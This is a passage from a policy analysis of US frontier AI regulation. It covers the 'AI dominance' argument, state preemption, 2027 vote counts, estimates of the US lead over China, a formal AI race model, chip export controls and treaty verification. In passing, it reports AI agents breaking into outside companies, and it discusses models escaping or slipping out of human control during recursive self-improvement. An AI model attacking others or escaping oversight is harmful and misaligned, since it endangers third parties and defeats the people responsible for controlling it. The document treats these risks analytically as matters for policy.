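| Temporary order on one model | Late court review; retaliation in a particular case | Statute mostly upheld; some orders overturned | Whether weights and AI output are speech |
| Compute cap | Burden on speech; agency's power to change the number | Upheld if the number is in the statute | Whether training is expression |
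| Ban on superintelligence | Vagueness | Criminal penalties at risk without clear rules | How precisely a law must define an AI system's ability |

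## How does the dominance argument change what Washington will do?

A limit that could survive in court still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Donald Trump judges AI policy largely by whether it keeps the United States ahead, and many of his opponents in Congress also promise to protect that lead. The two sides disagree about which policies would do so.

### The argument in the administration's documents

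Three days after returning to office, Trump made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." His order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that goal.

Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in an epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The officials who introduced the plan wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economically and militarily, The Hill reported. They compared this with winning the space race. Unlike the race to the moon, however, the AI race has no defined endpoint, so the argument could be used against limits for as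 long as any rival keeps building.

In December 2025 Trump used the goal of dominance to argue against regulation. He wrote in Executive Order 14365 that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" to win a race for "supremacy." The order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

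The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. As CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains, these are recommendations, and they bind neither Congress nor federal agencies.

Trump kept to this view after AI agents broke into outside companies in 2026. He dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and blamed them on "negative forces," according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He called the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" when he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep America ahead. The Associated Press reports that he also thinks the industry drives the stock market, so he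 might oppose a limit even if it did not weaken the country's position against China.

### The argument at its strongest

People who think AI is dangerous can still accept the case for dominance. A country with much better AI than its rivals could find flaws in their software, design weapons faster and do more research. Because AI can help build better AI, a small lead might grow. On this view, if American companies paused and China kept going, the dangerous systems would still be built, and the Chinese government would have more control over them.

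Leading also gives defenders an early warning. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in AGORA, says the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders, who could look for flaws in their own software before most attackers had a model as capable. If a Chinese company had built such a model first and published the weights, the defenders would have had no head start.

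The Hill found in July 2025 that outside observers generally didn't think the administration was overstating the race or its importance. The dominance argument still depends on how much a given limit would slow American companies and how China would respond.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, also accuses leading AI companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In August 2026 he called testing and approval before release a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses, and said China would win if models had to wait for approval. These remarks come from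 Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring and partisan account.

When Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development in September, Sacks replied "go ahead." According to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier and could slow it without a law, and that demanding their preferred rules before slowing down would look like "blackmail."

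The concern that developers would have to wait in line is a fair objection to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would require federal approval before release, but it doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act, under which developers could release models without permission.

There are good reasons to suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favors regulation but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could suit the leader. But the FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties would fall on roughly five of the largest developers, and a start-up below its compute threshold would have no duties under it. A company that wanted to keep small rivals out would normally ask for rules that burden them. Self-interest is easier to see in details such as the clause in Anthropic's October draft that would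 have stopped the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators.

Sacks's two positions are also hard to combine. If a slower American frontier lets China win, it shouldn't matter whether a law or a promise slowed it. He could answer that companies can end a voluntary slowdown much faster than an agency can lift a mandatory one. That is a reasonable objection to a permanent approval system, but a much weaker one to an order that expires after 45 days. His advice also doesn't address Amodei's point, which Karpf accepts, that commercial competition can push companies into a race to the bottom. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to competitors.

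Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He expects companies to be careful because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous lawsuits. The March framework might weaken this incentive because it would forbid states to penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model, such as a criminal's cyberattack. If "penalize" covers only fines, victims could still sue, but a company might not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

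### Different policies from the same premise

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have set up a federal office to review the most capable models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Requiring a review can be consistent with the goal in the bill's title, because a disaster caused by an American model could damage the country's lead far more than a review would.

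The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make similar promises. Obernolte said the bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan said an earlier draft would position the country to set the global standard, which the Action Plan's introduction says the winner of the AI race will do. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate's Democratic majority, promises comprehensive AI legislation "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation," as his spokeswoman told the AP in a story carried by WFTV.

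People who want to protect the lead disagree about chips too. The Action Plan called for stronger controls to deny adversaries advanced computing power, but in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia has long argued that it is better for Chinese developers to depend on American hardware than to build their own. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. At the speeds used earlier for a modern chip, Tencent's share alone could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days.

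In November, members of both parties pushed to add tighter chip controls to the annual defense bill, with support from both parties' House leaders. One candidate for inclusion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

All these people want the United States to lead, but some fear regulation most, while others most fear a disaster or helping a competitor. A senator's support for American dominance therefore doesn't reliably predict how that senator would vote on a limit on frontier AI.

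### Which limits are compatible with dominance?

The dominance argument is strongest against a general pause, which would stop every American developer but no Chinese ones. Stopping a single model sets the country back much less because its other companies can carry on. A security test sets it back even less, and officials can present the test as protection against foreign hackers.

| Policy | The administration's position | Complication |
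|---|---|---|
| General pause on training | Against | The objection is weaker if China also pauses |
| New federal AI regulator | Against | The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would sit in an existing department |
| Security tests | For, if voluntary | A bad result has no set consequence |
| Emergency stop for one model | Used export controls to do this in June 2026 | No published criteria |
| Chip export controls | For, in the Action Plan | Approved large sales to China |
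| One national rule | Strongly for | Wants it "minimally burdensome" |

The White House has opposed rules much milder than a pause. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 a White House office told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill." The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Publishing a safety plan doesn't reduce the number of chips available for training, so the White House probably opposed the bill more because it wanted a single national rule than because of the race against China.

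### The fight over state laws

The Senate had already rejected one attempt to displace state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

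The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. After the December order, the FTC voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. A doubtful legal theory can still affect policy if a state weakens its law in response before a court rejects the theory.

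Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while still letting states regulate how people use and deploy them. The draft would have displaced a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized." Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned the current minimum for AI regulation into a maximum.

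That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel in December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That seems right, since at the doubling time AISI calculated, the length of the software tasks a model can complete would grow roughly 380-fold in three years.

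The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers a narrower set of state laws. Section 9(b) would bar only new state requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could keep their general laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchases. Under that wording, a state might be able to cap training compute, which the June draft would clearly have prevented, though developers would surely challenge such a cap on other grounds.

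Trahan's outline of 19 November would change the clause to "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

A floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective. The Massachusetts proposal, for example, would require outside evaluations every four months rather than every six. If Massachusetts let unlicensed evaluators conduct them, a court would have to weigh more frequent checks against possibly worse ones. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to meet both sets of rules unless that was impossible.

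Industry groups say a floor would leave companies with the patchwork they have now. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. His group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, 131 of which passed in 2025, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety laws, which apply to a few companies with large legal departments. The December order's argument about start-ups is weak against frontier safety laws for the same reason.

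The case for one federal rule is stronger for catastrophic risks, since a cyberattack or an escaped model wouldn't stay in one state. Even Fiefia would leave those risks to the federal government.

### The Senate talks

Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had spent months negotiating a Senate bill on AI safety, but the talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the text, so any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

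Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a smaller bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control rather than the government (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). A single senator can block such a request. Kennedy called a broader AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and probably until the new Congress.

In November, after the election, Cruz said he hoped the two parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in 2027. Democrats also have to settle their own dispute over who would write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, while some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

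### The votes in 2027

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, counting independents who caucus with them. The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat votes against the party.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
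| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Trahan can therefore pass her bill in the House without Obernolte or any other Republican. Finding four Republican senators also looks possible, since Hawley has already sponsored a mandatory testing bill and Cruz wants some agreement on catastrophic risk. Overriding a veto is much harder because it would take about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Senate Republicans, and the FRONTIER Act had only three Republican sponsors.

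Polls give those Republicans some reason to consider it. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast." Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which most voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a cap on training, and the exit poll result includes voters who were mainly angry about a data center raising their electricity bills.

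Neither result shows how many people would accept a slower pace if they thought China would catch up. A survey experiment could measure this by asking everyone about the same limit, but first showing a sentence about Chinese competition to a randomly chosen half of them. If support were much lower in that half, Republicans who voted to override would be vulnerable to the dominance argument in their next campaign.

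The easier route is probably a bill that Trump would sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the March framework. The framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, which could support a testing program. Trump most wants a single national rule, so Democrats could offer broad preemption in exchange for binding limits. Trahan's new version, which sets a floor, would protect people better if it became law, but it gives Trump much less of what he wants and so less reason to sign it.

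Democrats could also attach a limit to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Congress overrode his veto of the annual defense bill in January 2021, so a veto might not be final. An emergency power over dangerous models would fit such a bill better than a training cap, because supporters could defend the power as a national security measure.

Committee chairs won't need Trump's agreement to investigate, and Senator Ed Markey joked after the election about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. The chairs could demand the unpublished testing framework and the Commerce Department's reasons for suspending Fable 5. Both would help Congress decide what a statute should require.

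## Would binding limits cost the United States its lead?

The claim that limits would cost the United States its lead depends on four premises: the lead is large enough to matter, limits would slow American developers, Chinese developers would not slow down too, and the leading country will gain lasting power. Someone could accept the last premise and still doubt that a 45-day order on one model would do any harm.

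### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most public estimates of the US lead over China compare open models with closed ones. This comparison is a reasonable guide to the gap between the countries because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But it leaves out unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been at the frontier, so its gap was longer than AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months. AISI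 also warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Epoch AI found that the best open models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap in score was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from 16 October, but it covers only cyber capabilities.

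| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Open and closed models on cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | Open and closed models on a general index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models on a cyber index | 6–7 months |

The October figure doesn't show that the gap has grown, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. The true gap may be longer than any of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as long on the private ones. If the same applied to Epoch's general index, its four-month gap would become nearly eight months. The post cautions that its data are imperfect and that some outside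 hosting services run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

These estimates also measure only how long ago a leader reached the follower's present ability. The follower may need much longer to reach the leader's present ability. In a June example from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

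Even a lead of a few months has a practical use, AISI points out, because it gives defenders time to prepare.

### How much of the lead would a delay use up?

The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The table compares it with longer delays, assuming each delay stopped all American progress while China carried on as before.

| Delay | Length | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead |
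|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 suspension | 18 days | 15% | 8% |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | 45 days | 37% | 21% |
| Provisional order and one final order | 135 days | 111% | 63% |
| One-year pause | 365 days | 300% | 171% |

The table greatly overstates how much the first three delays would reduce the US lead, because they apply to one model while other American companies keep working. Subtracting the full delay from the lead makes more sense for a general pause. On that assumption, a one-year pause would turn a lead of 4 to 7 months into a deficit of 5 to 8 months.

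But subtraction assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models, which is called distillation, and can see which products and methods worked. If American companies released nothing new, Chinese developers would lose some of this help. Suppose a share k of their progress depends on new American releases. After a pause of T months, a lead of L months would become

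L − (1 − k) × T

If a 12-month US pause slowed Chinese progress by half (k = 0.5), a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit. Nobody has a good estimate of k. It would probably start low, because Chinese developers could still copy American models already on sale, and rise as they ran out of things to learn from those models.

A joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives some slight evidence of this dependence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. The explanation may be that American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy.

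A limit on release could affect the lead very differently from a limit on training. If American companies kept improving a model internally while nobody in China could query it, the US lead might grow. Safety would still be a concern, because each company would be using its most powerful model with the fewest outsiders watching.

Reporting duties and audits would slow developers even less. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and in December its models were still the first to solve AISI's hardest cyber range. Losing a few weeks clearly didn't ruin the company, but this is weak evidence, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have built without the pauses.

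### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the standard model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has an ability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds a transformative AI. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

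A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose more safety than that without being overtaken.

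With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level (s) of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the follower minds losing less and has less reason to gamble, so the leader can choose 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

The next table shows how the danger depends on the number of teams and what they know. The figures assume full enmity, with each team's ability drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the middle column, teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, and choose a safety level of s = 1/n, where n is the number of teams. In the last column, they know every team's ability, and the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/(n + 1).

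| Teams | Chance of disaster, abilities unknown | Chance of disaster, abilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, having more teams makes it more likely that two are close together, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to almost nothing. Transparency rules could therefore make a close race more dangerous by revealing how capable each company's AI systems are. But the model doesn't include a regulator that uses this information to stop a company.

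The percentages aren't forecasts, because they assume that the winner takes everything, that each team chooses its level of safety only once, and that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. Many real precautions slow a team very little, and some, such as keeping agents from attacking other companies, make a product easier to sell.

The model partly supports both sides of the argument over limits. If a law made only the leader in the two-team example choose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would overtake it with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 70 to 80 percent. If the law made both teams choose 0.5, the same team would win as before and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 percent.

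American companies are also racing one another. Suppose two American teams have abilities of 0.90 and 0.88 and a Chinese team has 0.60. Under full enmity, the best team can choose safety of only 0.02 without falling behind its American rival. If a law required safety of at least 0.28 from both American teams, the best one would have a score of up to 0.62, still ahead of the Chinese team even if that team took no precautions. The chance of disaster would fall from 98 percent to 72 percent or a little less. In this example, a national limit improves safety and keeps an American team in first place, as long as the required safety is smaller than the lead over China.

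### Does the country in front gain lasting power?

The gaps in 2026 give some reason to doubt Trump's claim to reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins," as reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A capability doesn't give a lasting lead if a rival can match it in about half a year, and the rival's version may be cheaper. AISI estimates that a long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress.

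A lead could last if the leader's AI began to improve itself faster than anyone could copy it. This is possible, but a developer also seems most likely to lose control of its systems during such recursive self-improvement. People who expect it therefore have the strongest reasons to want both a lead and limits.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended the AI race in *Situational Awareness* (2024) partly on safety grounds. He argued that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to deal with dangers, which a lead of a month or two would not. This is a good argument for having a lead, but the extra time is useful only if someone slows down when a danger appears. A binding limit could make sure that happens.

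Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the narrower argument that the American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That argument counts against long pauses, but it is weaker against a short delay in public release if defenders already have access to the model.

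In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, they argue, a rival has reason to attack before that country gets it, and a system that powerful might escape the country's control anyway. Both countries would then prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, but they want the United States to stay competitive.

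According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. If he is right, the country that built such a system first wouldn't gain lasting power from it, because no country would control it.

These criticisms apply best to a race for superintelligence. A country could still gain a lot from better ordinary AI, such as cheaper weapons design or faster drug research, without risk of losing control of it.

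### China's own rules on release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. Many American proposals also leave out internal use.

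The assessments largely concern forbidden political content and seem to offer little protection against the catastrophes listed in the FRONTIER Act. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help the British and American testers develop exploits. But Chinese companies narrowed the gap AISI measured while subject to these assessments. This is evidence that a country can require checks before release without wrecking its AI industry, though a serious test for biological or cyber weapons could take much longer.

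### Chip controls and the Nvidia scandal

Export controls on chips could slow China without its agreement, so the United States would lose less of its lead by limiting its own AI developers. But the controls have been poorly enforced. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times finding that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or build servers with them. Some of the companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

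In late October the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless," and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

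The handling of the Megaspeed investigation matters more for judging the controls. According to the Times, Commerce agents had been investigating suspected smuggling for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce says it handled the matter properly, but it did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after the scandal became public.

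Commerce's rule of 16 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. It requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that the White House didn't want to leave the drafting to Commerce.

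Tighter controls may also become less effective over time. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind." Trump conceded that if the United States refuses to sell chips, China will develop its own. China has also threatened countermeasures, and its control of rare earth minerals makes that threat more credible.

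### Could each country check the other's training?

A mutual cap on training would need verification, because each government would suspect the other of cheating. Akash Wasil and colleagues survey the options in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). A country can look for large data centers by satellite, watch electricity use and customs records, and encourage whistleblowers without the other's permission. Inspecting data centers and chip factories, or putting reporting devices in chips, requires the other country's cooperation.

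Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a more exact method. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were processing, and the developer would keep a record of each large training run. Inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched a declared run. Inspectors could also repeat short stretches of training to confirm the record was genuine.

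Inspectors could check a fairly small sample of chips. If a country had declared a million chips and was secretly using 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. But if the 10,000 chips had been smuggled in and never declared, checking declared chips would not find them. Inspection therefore depends on knowing where the chips are, and the record on preventing smuggling has been poor so far.

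Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, Lau and colleagues report. This would help track Nvidia's chips but not the ones China makes for itself. Shavit's method also needs hardware that a government can't tamper with, and both governments would have to give rivals access close to some of their most valuable secrets. A cap on very large training runs looks feasible after some years of preparation. A treaty limiting smaller runs, or how much AI research AI systems do, would be much harder to check.

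### What the US-China dialogue has produced

China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026," while China said "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

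It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but press accounts of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

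The main reported result was an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding doesn't limit AI training or release, so it wouldn't commit China to matching an American limit on either.

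Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulation, but at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his argument that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

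The incident channel is the part most likely to work, since neither government wants to mistake an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule would meet the first requirement in the United States, so in this case a binding duty on American companies would help the country reach a notification agreement with China.
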